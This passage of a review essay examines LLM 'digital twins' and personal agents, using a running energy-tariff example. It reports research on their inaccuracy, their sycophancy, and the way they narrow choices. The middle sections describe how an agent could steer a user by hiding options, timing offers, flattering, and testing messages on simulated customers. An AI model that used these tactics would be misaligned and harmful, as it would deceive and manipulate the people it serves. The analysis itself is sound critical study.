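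The researchers found five patterns of distortion in the twins' errors. The most basic, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins are too alike. The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full-profile twin's answers differed from its own human's by 0.252 on average, but differed from those of the same model with no profile by only 0.175. So a twin of Ana built this way would resemble the underlying language model more than it resembled Ana.

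The twins' answers also tended toward stereotypes. They were only 0.132 away from the answers of twins given only demographics, which suggests that the model relied mostly on facts like age and income, even when it had other information about the person. This fits the finding from simulated chat histories that models do worst when a user's preference contradicts the stereotype.

A third problem was that twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues call this representation bias.

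The twins' answers also showed ideological biases. Compared with their humans' answers, they expressed more trust in people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more support for regulating fees and surcharges. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. That last bias would be a serious flaw in an agent that decides which of Ana's data to share.

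Finally, the twins were too rational. They typically answered factual questions perfectly where real participants made mistakes. They also failed to reproduce the compromise effect, people's tendency to pick the middle option. In one new experiment, they didn't show a default effect either, the tendency to favor whichever option is already selected. But they showed a strong default effect in a famous experiment, probably because descriptions of it were in the model's training data. This makes success on well-known experiments poor evidence that a twin works.

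If Ana tends to stay on whatever tariff she already has, a hyper-rational twin will mispredict her, but it might still give her good advice. Peng and colleagues suggest that such systems may be more promising as well-informed advisers than as copies of people. That seems sensible for energy tariffs, where Ana wouldn't want her agent to imitate her inertia.

The twins fall short partly because people are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues also trained XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning model, on other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even with 650 people's answers and the full profiles, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins had seen no answers to the new questions, yet they matched the correlation XGBoost reached with about 180 people's answers. This is useful to a market researcher who wants to avoid running a survey, but less useful to Ana,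 because on accuracy the twins only matched XGBoost trained on about 75 people's answers.

### Personality questionnaires

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran six other models on tasks from Twin-2K-500 and got similar results. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across questions for each person were medium to large, so reporting only those would have made the twins look much better.

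The models differed more in how well they reproduced human biases. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 effects that participants showed, while Gemma 4 31B reproduced five. Some of the gaps between models and people were very large. In a vaccine scenario testing whether people prefer the risk of doing nothing, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but the five models with reported figures had refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4%.

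Zhang and Ma also varied the information they gave the twins for predicting personality. Full profiles worked best, but a smaller set of answers chosen for their relevance to personality did nearly as well, and demographics alone did worse. For decisions about bills, a few conversations on that subject might therefore help Ana's agent more than thousands of messages about other things.

Agents often have to work from casual writing, which is harder to use than survey answers. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked the models to fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. On openness to experience, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. Two small models, Gemma and Llama 3.1, had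 an error of 0.47 without reading any posts, so GPT-4's advantage over random scores may not mean it learned anything from the posts.

This is probably because most people in this sample were very open, with a median score of 4.25 out of 5, so a model could do well by describing everyone as open. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and 1.1 for the least open quarter, so its low average error hid how badly it described unusual people.

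When the researchers gave GPT-4 the person's actual personality scores, it could turn them into fairly consistent questionnaire answers. This suggests it had more trouble inferring a personality than acting one out. The test was hard, with only about 870 words of posts per person, and all four models are old. Newer models may do better, but the average error alone would not show whether they do.

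### A better result from panel data

Kinzinger and Hartmann got much higher scores. They built twins of 500 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984, using up to 766 answers from each person. Three fairly small open models (Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3) predicted the same people's answers to 183 other questions.

Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, and Qwen 3 had the highest correlation, 0.590, about three times what Peng and colleagues found. Personal information improved accuracy. In one set-up, Qwen 3 scored 65–66% with an empty profile, 70.6% with basic demographics and 76.2% with all the information. Twins weren't always too alike, as Qwen 3's answers had almost the same spread as the real ones.

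The gap may be partly due to the kinds of questions asked. Kinzinger and Hartmann split the survey's questions at random, so the twins had many answers on the same subjects as the test questions. Much of the survey is about people's circumstances, such as work, housing, income and migration history, and these facts tend to be correlated. Only about 4% of the test questions were about attitudes, values and personality. Peng and colleagues asked people about new situations, mostly what they thought or would do. A twin could be good at inferring that Ana rents her flat but bad at predicting whether she would accept a tariff that cuts her power at peak times.

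The researchers' own explanation is that the German survey contains more information that distinguishes one person from another. Both explanations could be true, and separating them would require a test with the same people and both kinds of question.

In the same study, going from basic demographics to a full profile raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the hardest third of the questions but by only 2.2 on the easiest third, where the most common answer was usually right anyway. Giving the twins three quarters of the answers produced most of the benefit. Choosing the questions on which people differ most worked no better than choosing at random, although Kinzinger and Hartmann didn't test choosing by relevance.

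When the twins had all the information, they were more accurate with the raw questions and answers than with a written summary. In one example, a woman chose the lowest of six options, "does not apply at all", for a statement about getting annoyed when others take attention away from her. The summary recorded only that she doesn't get annoyed. An agent that keeps a short page of notes about Ana is likely to lose this kind of detail.

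### Twins that go shopping

Answering a survey question is easier than choosing a product from a large shop. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people use Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to look for things like a $400 monitor or a hiking jacket. They built a twin of each person from a survey of their demographics, personality and shopping habits, and from the person's own description of their daily routine. The twins ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and did the same tasks on the real website.

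People and twins largely agreed on whether to buy something, with an F1 score of 0.9 out of 1, but they chose the same product in only about 2% of cases. Their first questions to Rufus were somewhat similar, but the sessions soon diverged.

Both numbers are hard to interpret. The tasks told people to put a suitable product in their basket, so agreement on whether to buy was easy to reach. Amazon also sells so many jackets that the same person might choose a different one a week later, and it may be just as good. Sun and colleagues didn't repeat the tasks with the same people, so we can't compare the 2% with how often people match their own earlier choices. The result does show that a twin can get the general decision right and still choose a different product, which matters more when the choice is a year-long energy contract.

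### What personal agents do to variety

An agent can also predict each choice fairly well and still change the overall pattern. Suppose Ana's agent orders her takeaways too, and that she would choose Italian food 60% of the time, Thai 25% and Indian 15% if she ordered herself. An agent that always orders Italian will match her choice on 60% of evenings, but she will never get Thai or Indian. One that orders in the same proportions as Ana would, without knowing what she wants that evening, will preserve the pattern but match her choice only about 45% of the time (0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15²).

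Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested whether language models narrow people's choices in this way. They measured distinctiveness, which is how unpopular a person's choices are with everyone else, and diversity, which is how varied one person's choices are. Their measure of topical diversity is normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ ÷ log₂ k

Here k is the number of categories and pᵢ is the share of choices in category i. The result is 1 if someone spreads their choices evenly and 0 if they all fall into one category. If 70% of choices fall into one of four categories and 10% into each of the others, the result is about 0.68.

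The first study used over 110,000 pages that 1,000 American Facebook users had followed. The researchers gave GPT-4o 50 pairs of pages for each user and had it pick one from each pair. The user already followed both pages, but the model wasn't told this. GPT-4o made the picks as a generic agent, with no information about the user, and as a personal agent, given the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. The researchers compared both agents' picks with random picks from the same pairs.

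In the second study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 films, books and podcasts. Agents running on GPT-5 mini then chose from the same lists. This time, the personal agent had a summary of the person's ChatGPT history. The table shows how far the agents' choices differed from the human baseline, in standard deviations.

| | Facebook pages: generic agent | Facebook pages: personal agent | Films, books, podcasts: generic agent | Films, books, podcasts: personal agent |
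|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Topical diversity | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | No significant difference |
| Psychological diversity | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agents made people's choices more mainstream in both studies, and by a large amount in the second. Personal agents mostly avoided this, and in the second study they picked more obscure items than people picked for themselves. But personal agents reduced psychological diversity in both studies. The Facebook study measured this diversity by how much the personalities of the pages' followers varied, and the other study measured it by how much the items differed from one another, using numerical representations of them.

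The paper's claim that agents reduce both distinctiveness and diversity is therefore too broad for personal agents. The evidence that they narrow one person's choices is more consistent, but the effects are small, and topical diversity didn't fall in the second study. The Facebook baseline is also artificial, because people don't choose at random between two pages they already follow.

In further tests in the second study, the losses were larger when the agent chose one item at a time and when it knew the person's past choices in the same area, such as films they had picked. This is more worrying for real products, because a shopping agent with access to someone's order history works this way. With most personal agents, people with unusually varied tastes were also generally no more likely than others to get varied selections. Agents that knew past choices in the same area were better at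 preserving this difference between people, especially when they picked everything at once.

### Whether owners notice

Ana sees only her own twin, and she rarely learns what she would have chosen without it. Even experts find it hard to predict how twins behave. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five experiments, such as how likely people would be to stay on a green energy plan after being enrolled by default. The average effect among real people fell within the 95% confidence interval of the experts' predictions in all five experiments, but the average effect among twins fell outside it in three.

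In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) studied what owners think, on a subject very close to Ana's case. He recruited 12 people in the UK, who varied in age, finances and experience of AI, to help design agents that would represent their preferences about household energy.

Each person first filled in a survey about their values, personality, attitudes and home. GPT-5, running in Microsoft 365 Copilot, turned the answers into a description that addressed the person as "you". Participants then corrected the description and added to it in an online interview scheduled for an hour. Some toned down flattering passages, such as one that called a participant environmentally responsible. Others added facts they thought the agent needed, such as a health condition that meant they couldn't turn the heating down.

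The participant then answered three energy scenarios aloud and looked at the agent's answers to the same scenarios. If the answers differed too much, the system updated the description using what the participant had said, and the agent answered again. The description sometimes needed very specific instructions. For example, the agents kept supporting a social tariff, which gives struggling households cheaper energy, until the description included an explicit statement that the person preferred other kinds of help.

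Afterwards, participants completed a survey with five new scenarios, and their agents answered the same scenarios separately. The survey also asked whether the agent represented their preferences well. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed.

The agents' answers to the new scenarios didn't justify that much confidence. Some agents matched their owners' support or opposition on every proposal, while others disagreed on nearly all of them. In only one case did an agent and its owner hold strong opposing views, but milder disagreements were common. The agents did best when the participants mostly agreed with one another, which is when their individual descriptions mattered least.

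The errors were also systematic. The agents never chose "neither" when asked whether they supported or opposed a proposal, though participants sometimes did. One participant had complained in the interview that the agent missed a "50/50 grey area view". The agents were more likely than the participants to give strong opinions, and their answers were much more alike. On numerical questions, the agents' answers clustered around the middle of the scale, while the participants' varied widely.

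One scenario proposed charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the owner opposed it. The owners worried about needing the car urgently, whereas the agents cited the benefits to the grid. The interviews hadn't covered electric cars, so the agents tended to refer to their "core values" instead. In another scenario, a participant opposed a proposal because a family with a sick child might be unable to keep warm. That participant's agent supported it and asked for "strong transparency and safeguards".

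Correcting an agent could also make it too rigid. The participant who had opposed social tariffs in the interview was neutral about a later proposal that involved them, but the agent opposed it because of the earlier correction. An agent would make the same mistake if it inferred a lasting preference for cheap tariffs from one month when Ana was short of money.

### Why people might trust a poor twin

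Fell suggests that helping to design an agent can work as an "overtrust engine", which makes people trust the agent more while hiding its faults. The most straightforward of the several causes he proposes is that participants saw a biased sample of the agent's answers. In the interview, an answer either matched reasonably well or they could fix it, so most people finished with a run of good answers. They never saw how the agent did on the new scenarios or learned during the process where its tested abilities ended.

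Another possible cause is the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept vague statements as accurate descriptions of themselves, as many do with horoscopes. An agent that says it wants choice and transparency will sound right to almost anyone. Participants may have been even more inclined to see such answers as personal because they had watched their own details go into the description.

They may also have valued the agents more because they had helped make them, a bias psychologists call the IKEA effect. They seemed pleased when an answer matched, so they may have remembered the successes better than the failures.

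Some agents gave answers that made their owners look good. One participant wanted a social tariff to vary by time of day, partly because it might discourage people from watching television. The agent pointed out that struggling households might find it hard to shift their energy use. The participant then said that the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want", although it had raised a concern that the participant hadn't. Several people preferred the agent's answer to their own, and some changed their minds, so an owner's agreement doesn't always mean that the agent has learned what the owner thought.

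None of the participants could have spotted the pattern from their own agent alone. One agent's support for slower car charging looks like an individual opinion, and only comparing all 12 agents shows that they lean the same way. If millions of households used agents like these, energy companies and regulators might see far more agreement among customers than there is.

The study is too small to show how common any of this is, and Fell does not treat the numbers as estimates for a wider population. He used one model and one set of scenarios, and the participants had volunteered for research on energy and AI. Most had no settled views on these subjects, so some of the disagreement may come from people who would have answered differently on another day. Fell didn't ask them the same questions twice, so he can't separate the agents' errors from the owners' inconsistency. But that inconsistency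 can't easily explain why the agents were never neutral or why they were so alike. The much larger study by Peng and colleagues also found that twins vary too little.

The evidence for the causes is weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. Everyone in the study helped design their agent, so there was no comparison group to show whether designing it increased their trust. The ten who strongly agreed were also judging the answers they had seen, which were mostly good. A stronger test would give some people a ready-made agent and others, without telling them, an agent made for somebody else. If people rated a stranger's agent almost as highly as their own, the Barnum effect would be a convincing explanation.

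## How a user profile can be used to steer a decision

A twin can be wrong about most of Ana's opinions, such as her views on luxury goods or hiring algorithms, and still help someone to steer her. A company that wants to sell her a tariff only needs to know which of her decisions could easily go either way and what might sway her.

### A small push on a close decision

The choice model that an agent uses to infer Ana's preferences also shows why close decisions matter. Let A be the tariff that somebody wants her to choose and B the alternative. Influence can enter the formula as a push, b, added to the difference between the two utilities:

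P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB + b)))

The push represents anything that makes Ana more likely to choose A without changing either tariff, such as a better position on the screen. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration, and b is 0.5 throughout.

| Ana's starting position | uA − uB | Chance of A without the push | Chance of A with the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0 | 50% | 62% |
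| Settled on B | −2 | 12% | 18% |
| Firmly settled on B | −4 | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| Settled on A | 2 | 88% | 92% |

In every row, the push multiplies the odds of choosing A by the same factor, exp(0.5), or about 1.65, but this raises the probability most when it starts near 50%. A company that sends 100 messages would gain about 12 sales if the customers are undecided, six if they are settled on B, and one if they are firmly settled on B.

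An agent can therefore use a profile to find the decisions on which a person is nearly undecided. Ana may be unwilling to compromise on renewable power but torn about whether to fix her price, and an agent that knows this can focus on the price.

A profile can also make the push larger by helping the agent choose a better argument or moment. If three pushes of 0.5 simply added up, they would take an undecided person to 82% and someone settled on B to 38%. Real influences probably don't simply add up, since a second reminder about winter bills is likely to have less effect than the first.

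### Options, facts, style and timing

An agent can change Ana's decision by choosing which options she sees, without persuading her. Suppose that three tariffs suit her, and that her favourite has a utility of 1 and the other two have a utility of 0. With more than two options, the model makes the chance of each one proportional to exp(utility), so she would pick her favourite 58% of the time and each of the others 21% of the time. If the agent drops the favourite from the list, each of the others rises to 50%. To raise one of them to 50% with the favourite still on the list, the agent would have to push its utility up by about 1.3.

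The agent needs the profile to know which tariff to drop. Ana would find this harder to challenge than a bad recommendation, because she can't weigh a tariff she has never seen. The agent could also add an expensive tariff that she would never buy, so that the one it favours becomes the middle option, which people tend to pick. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that a twin that acts unprompted may frame a person's options before the person has begun to deliberate.

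Tying facts to Ana's circumstances is easier to defend. "Fixed tariffs protect you from price rises" is true for everyone, while "this tariff would have cut your January bill by £70" gives her something she can check and use. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this with simulated clients who had detailed profiles. In one debate, the client complained that protests block traffic and bother friends. The persuader switched from abstract principles to what protests achieve in practice, and got the client to reconsider. In a counselling scenario, another persuader recommended journaling and grounding techniques to a client who wanted quick results. The advice sounded reasonable but didn't suit the client.

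The persuaders normally had to work out what the client was like from the conversation. When Han and colleagues gave them the full profile and told them to plan around it, their persuasion scores in the debates rose by 18.24% on average, and all ten models improved. Inaccurate profiles had little effect, so the instruction to plan probably doesn't explain the gain by itself. But one model, DeepSeek-v3.2, both played the clients and scored the conversations. In a small check with five people and 50 conversations, scores with human clients correlated at only 0.45 to 0.50 with scores from simulated versions of the same people. The result shows that models can use a profile, and a later section covers how much this influences real people.

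The evidence on style is more limited. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studied debates between GPT-5 and people, rating GPT-5's messages for their use of logic, emotion and authority. In 32 conversations on standard debating topics, people changed their views less when the messages relied more on authority, and 750 debates from an earlier experiment showed a similar pattern. Logic and emotion made no clear difference on average. The styles were not assigned at random, so GPT-5 may have cited more experts when people resisted its arguments. Averages also hide differences between people that a profile would record. If Ana distrusts experts from the energy industry, her agent can avoid citing them and write to her the way a neighbour would.

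Timing can matter even when the message stays the same. Suppose that Ana's difference in utility is −2 on a rested morning and −0.5 at eleven at night, when saying yes is easier than reading the terms. Her chance of accepting the same offer rises from 12% to 38%. A good assistant also times its messages, for instance by reminding her about the tariff two weeks before her contract ends. Bonagiri and colleagues are concerned about interventions at moments the person would not have chosen, and Ana probably would not choose to decide on a year-long contract at eleven at night.

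### Agreeing with what the user already believes

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose Ana remarks that fixed tariffs are always a bad deal. An agent that has seen her choose cheap variable tariffs may agree, and she will then reject a fixed tariff that would have suited her. Such agreement reinforces whatever she was already inclined to choose. A supplier could exploit this by having the agent correct her mistakes only when they would lose the supplier a sale.

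In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about a user makes models more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, asking about 90 each on average. The researchers then gave five models either a student's conversations or a memory profile built from them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. They had adapted the conflicts from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user was at fault in any way.

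| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with memory profile | Change with conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

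The short profiles mostly had a much larger effect than the conversations they came from. This may be partly because the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations that contained nothing about the user (Llama 4 Scout by 15 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9). The Llama figures need extra caution because the researchers had to exclude 38% of the students' conversations after Llama answered with gibberish.

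Jain and colleagues also had two of the models explain political topics, and asked the students how closely each explanation matched their own views. Giving the models the students' conversations made no difference overall, but the match improved by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. So an agent with a more accurate twin of Ana may also reflect her opinions back to her more.

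An agent should agree with a user who is right, as when Ana says that her January bill was too high and it was. The user was in the wrong in all ten Reddit conflicts, so that test couldn't distinguish deserved agreement from flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) labelled each user's claim in advance (for example, as false, disputed or impossible to verify) and counted agreement as a failure only when the claim called for correction or qualification. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from 953 invented people.

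Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile had little effect. The increase was about the same whether the stakes for the user were high or moderate.

The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. After about 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and coding questions, it added 3.87 points. After an equally long conversation with the same invented person, it added only 1.82, perhaps because the model had already learned most of what the profile contained. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that memory systems should sometimes withhold the profile, for instance when the user needs a factual correction. Ana's agent needs her meter readings to compare tariffs,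 but it can tell her that a tariff has an exit fee without knowing what she likes to hear.

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, found a larger effect with commercial and open-source memory systems, though on older models. Some of their questions contained a factual mistake related to the user's interests. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting such mistakes without memory, and between 37.8 and 44.4 with any of four memory systems. Qwen3-32B fell from 92.4 to between 52.1 and 59.8. On average, the models gave each piece of retrieved memory more than twice as much attention as each piece of the question.

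Developers can also unintentionally train a model to agree too much. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on rubrics for 20 such values. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for versions trained on rubrics that favoured the opposite values. That gap is small, especially as the researchers had picked values they expected to cause trouble. But a supplier that asks only for a supportive energy adviser could get one that agrees with Ana's mistakes.

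### Rehearsing on a simulated customer

A company can also test an offer on simulated customers before showing it to real ones. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve such studies for industry partners. In one, about 98% of the simulated customers thought a cheap introductory subscription was a good deal, but only about 51% would have subscribed, mainly because they didn't want a recurring payment. A company could respond by offering fairer renewal terms or by making the existing ones harder to notice.

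Another partner wanted to reword its contracts without risking its relationships with actual clients. Simulated clients accepted a version with new payment and liability terms more often than one with only new liability terms, by 17.25 percentage points. When the researchers left out the client descriptions, the preference reversed, and the liability-only version led by 15.5 points. They had also assembled the prompts differently, so the missing descriptions may not fully explain the reversal. Zhu and colleagues treat all of these results as hypotheses to test on people.

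Those studies used crowds of invented customers. A company with a twin of Ana could write 100 versions of an offer, test them on the twin and send her the version that worked best. Bonagiri and colleagues point out that a twin might run such simulations without the person knowing.

The winning message may be much less effective than it looks. Suppose that the real pushes of the 100 messages vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, while errors in the simulation have a standard deviation of 0.6. The best of the 100 will typically seem to have a push of about 1.6, enough to take an undecided Ana from 50% to 83%. But only a tenth of the variation in the scores is real (0.2² ÷ (0.2² + 0.6²)), so the expected push on the actual Ana is about 0.16, which takes her to 54%. The message won mostly because the simulation overestimated its effect. Testing 1,000 messages would raise the apparent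 push to about 2.0, but the real one only to about 0.2.

An optimiser can also learn to exploit errors that always run in the same direction. For example, an optimiser trained on one of the overly rational survey-based twins might learn not to preselect a tariff, even though preselection would work well on Ana. It might also favour long, closely argued messages, which a language model reads in full but Ana would skim.

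Moore and colleagues compared simulated and real people. They asked participants for their opinion after every message from the persuader, which shows when and how far a belief changes. Of the 84 people in this analysis, 44 hardly changed their opinion. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early on, then gradually went part of the way back. A language model that simply played the part of a person didn't behave like this. Another model rated how human the participants seemed, and gave the simulated people 64.7 out of 100 and the real people 80.0.

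The researchers also built a more structured simulated person, which keeps a small network of beliefs. It breaks each message into separate claims and adjusts the beliefs they affect before replying. This version scored 81.3. When faced with a persuader that the researchers call naive, the ordinary simulated person moved 0.076 towards the persuader's position on a scale from 0 to 1, while the structured one moved 0.069 away. The ranking of leading models as persuaders also depended on which simulated person they had to persuade.

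Moore and colleagues liken this to reward hacking, in which an AI system learns to score well on a measure without achieving what the measure was meant to track. A persuader trained on a simulation that is too easily persuaded would learn tactics that work on the simulation but may not work on Ana. This gives her only a little protection, because a company can test the messages that persuaded the simulation on real customers and keep the ones that work.

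### When the supplier earns a commission

All these routes can serve Ana's interests or somebody else's, depending on the agent's objective. Suppose that two fixed tariffs are identical except that one costs her £60 a year more and pays an £80 commission to the company that supplies her agent. An agent designed to serve only her interests will recommend the cheaper tariff, but one that gives a pound of commission the same weight as a pound of Ana's money will recommend the more expensive one, even if nobody programmed it to mislead her, because £80 is more than £60.

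Retailers' own agents have a more obvious conflict of interest. Walmart runs ads in Sparky, its shopping assistant. Digiday's *Walmart Connect takes a play out of the Amazon playbook* covered the announcement of the ads, and EMARKETER's *Walmart bets on agentic AI with advertising assistant, Sparky ads* reports that they followed a brief pilot. A shopper who asks Sparky for a recommendation is therefore relying on a company that sells both the products and advertising for them.

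Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, also said in February 2026 that Sparky's users have baskets about 35% bigger than other customers', according to Digiday's *Walmart says AI users build 35% bigger baskets than others*. In August, he told investors that customers who shop with Sparky spend 40% more per order than those who don't, according to a transcript of the call in Statementdog's *沃爾瑪 (WMT) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. This is the source of the "almost 40%" that Lindsay Owens, the consumer protection expert, mentioned to CBS News. She thinks such data suggest that some agents could be trying to get their users to spend more.

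They might be, but the gap could come entirely from who chooses to use Sparky, and for what. Suppose a big weekly shop costs $100 and a quick top-up costs $40, with or without Sparky. If half of the orders from Sparky's users are weekly shops, their average is $70. If one in six of the other orders is a weekly shop, their average is $50. Orders from Sparky's users are then 40% larger on average, even though Sparky hasn't changed anyone's spending. This is quite plausible, since Furner's example of a Sparky user was someone planning a week of high-protein meals.

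Customer Experience Dive reports that Walmart made a similar comparison on the same call, saying that members of its paid Walmart+ programme spend about four times as much as non-members. It seems more likely that people who already shop there a lot choose to pay for membership than that joining makes a customer spend four times as much.

To measure Sparky's effect, Walmart could offer it to a random half of its customers and compare the two halves' total spending, including that of customers who were offered Sparky and ignored it. Total spending matters because someone who places bigger orders may place fewer of them. Even if Sparky did increase spending, that wouldn't prove it works against its users, who may just be remembering more of what they need. Furner also said that Sparky recognises ingredients a customer has recently bought, so that they don't buy them twice. This should make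 some baskets smaller.

### When tailoring becomes manipulation

Ana's two fixed tariffs are a useful test of theories of manipulation. On a Saturday morning, when she is rested, the agent shows her the more expensive one alongside her current variable tariff. It truthfully tells her that this fixed tariff would have prevented her high bill last January, but it doesn't mention the cheaper fixed tariff. A line at the bottom of the screen says that the supplier may earn a commission. Ana thinks it over and switches.

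In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that manipulation is hidden influence, which covertly takes over someone's decision by exploiting their vulnerabilities. They argue that digital services are well suited to this because they hold a lot of data about their users and show them little of how the services work. Whether the influence on Ana is hidden depends on what she has to be unaware of. She knows that the agent is recommending something and could know about the commission, but she doesn't know that it left out a better tariff. If everything she doesn't notice counted as hidden, almost all personalisation would be hidden influence, including a ranking that put the best tariff at the top.

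That is one reason to require that the agent also exploited a weakness. If the agent had made its offer at eleven at night, the case would be easy to judge. On Saturday morning, the only possible weakness is Ana's dislike of large bills, and it isn't clear that this is one. If she would gladly pay £60 a year to avoid a nasty surprise, it is a preference that a good adviser should respect, but if the thought of a large bill makes her panic and stop comparing prices, it is a weakness that a seller can exploit. Her profile might say "hates unexpectedly large bills" in either case.

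An older idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, which explains why flattery and offers to tired people seem wrong. But on Saturday Ana drew a sensible conclusion from a true and relevant fact. By this account, the agent didn't manipulate her, even though it controlled the information she reasoned from. A defender could reply that the omission deceived her, since she would naturally assume that her own agent had shown her the best fixed tariff. That reply seems right to the extent that the agent presents itself as working for her. It seems weaker for a shop's assistant, which nobody expects to recommend a rival.

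Michael Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, rejects the idea that manipulation has to be hidden. People often notice that a relative is making them feel guilty, and give in anyway. Klenk calls influence manipulative when the influencer chooses a method because they want it to work, and doesn't care whether it helps the other person see the reasons for and against. His account gives the clearest answer in Ana's case. If the supplier's system chose the message about the January bill because it sold the most tariffs, the influence was careless in Klenk's sense, and a more prominent notice about the commission wouldn't change that.

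This verdict implies that a lot of ordinary advertising is manipulative too. It also implies that an honest adviser and a careless one could send Ana the same message, and only the careless one would be manipulating her. Ana couldn't tell from the screen which adviser she was dealing with, but someone with access to the supplier's system could find out by checking what it was built to maximise.

Sycophancy is hard to classify under Klenk's account too. A model that learned to agree with users because it was graded on supportiveness has no intentions in the ordinary sense, and its developers may have sincerely wanted to help. One could still call them careless if they measured whether users felt supported but never checked whether the answers were right.

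Defenders of personalisation argue that advice is better when it fits the person's situation. Without Ana's profile, an agent would recommend whatever suits the average household, and she would have to work out for herself that a night-time tariff suits someone who runs the washing machine after nine. This argument is convincing when the agent uses the profile to select facts and options that help her judge a tariff. It is less convincing when the agent uses the profile to choose a style of presentation, and it doesn't justify choosing an hour because she is tired then.

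On Saturday, the agent recommended a fixed tariff to Ana even though a cheaper fixed tariff would have suited her better. It suggested a fixed price because of her profile, but it chose that particular tariff because of the commission. Running the agent again with the same profile and no commission would separate the two influences. If the recommendation changes, the agent was using what it knows about Ana to sell to her.

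## How an agent can change the preferences it learns from

So far, Ana's preferences have stayed the same while her agent, or the company behind it, tried to influence one decision. Over months, the agent's choices can also change what Ana wants and the information in her profile, and the agent learns from both.

### The feedback loop

The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes personalisation as a closed loop. Ana's agent uses her profile to decide which tariffs to show her. She picks one and gets used to it, and the agent adds her choice to the profile for next time. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) presents an agent that works this way. It checks its memory of the user before it acts, asks if a request is unclear, and afterwards saves the user's feedback to the memory. This helps it keep up with preferences as they change, but the feedback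 doesn't show whether the agent caused the change.

The loop can change what Ana actually prefers. Suppose the agent keeps putting cheap variable tariffs at the top of the list and telling her how much they saved her. After a year, she may care less about a predictable bill than she used to. If she would now pick a variable tariff from a complete list without the agent, her preference has changed.

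The loop can also change the agent's record of Ana's preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Suppose that, when offered both kinds of tariff, she would choose a fixed one with probability 0.8 if she prefers fixed tariffs and 0.3 if she doesn't. The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that she prefers them, but shows her only fixed tariffs, and she signs three in a row. If it treats these as free choices, it raises that probability to 0.95 (0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.3³)). But the agent gave her no other option, so her choices contain no information about her preference and the probability should still be 0.5.

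An agent can change the preferences it learns from without anyone intending to manipulate the user. Bonagiri and colleagues list feedback loops among the ordinary causes of error in twins, and note that Maya's work twin might infer her values from emails she wrote under time pressure and to her superiors. If the twin then drafts deferential replies and she sends them because she is busy, her sent mail will seem to confirm what the twin inferred.

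Designers sometimes deliberately change how people express their preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is about getting people's answers to fit the model of choice that a learning algorithm assumes. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output.) This could make the record of people's preferences more accurate if it changes only how they answer, not what they want.

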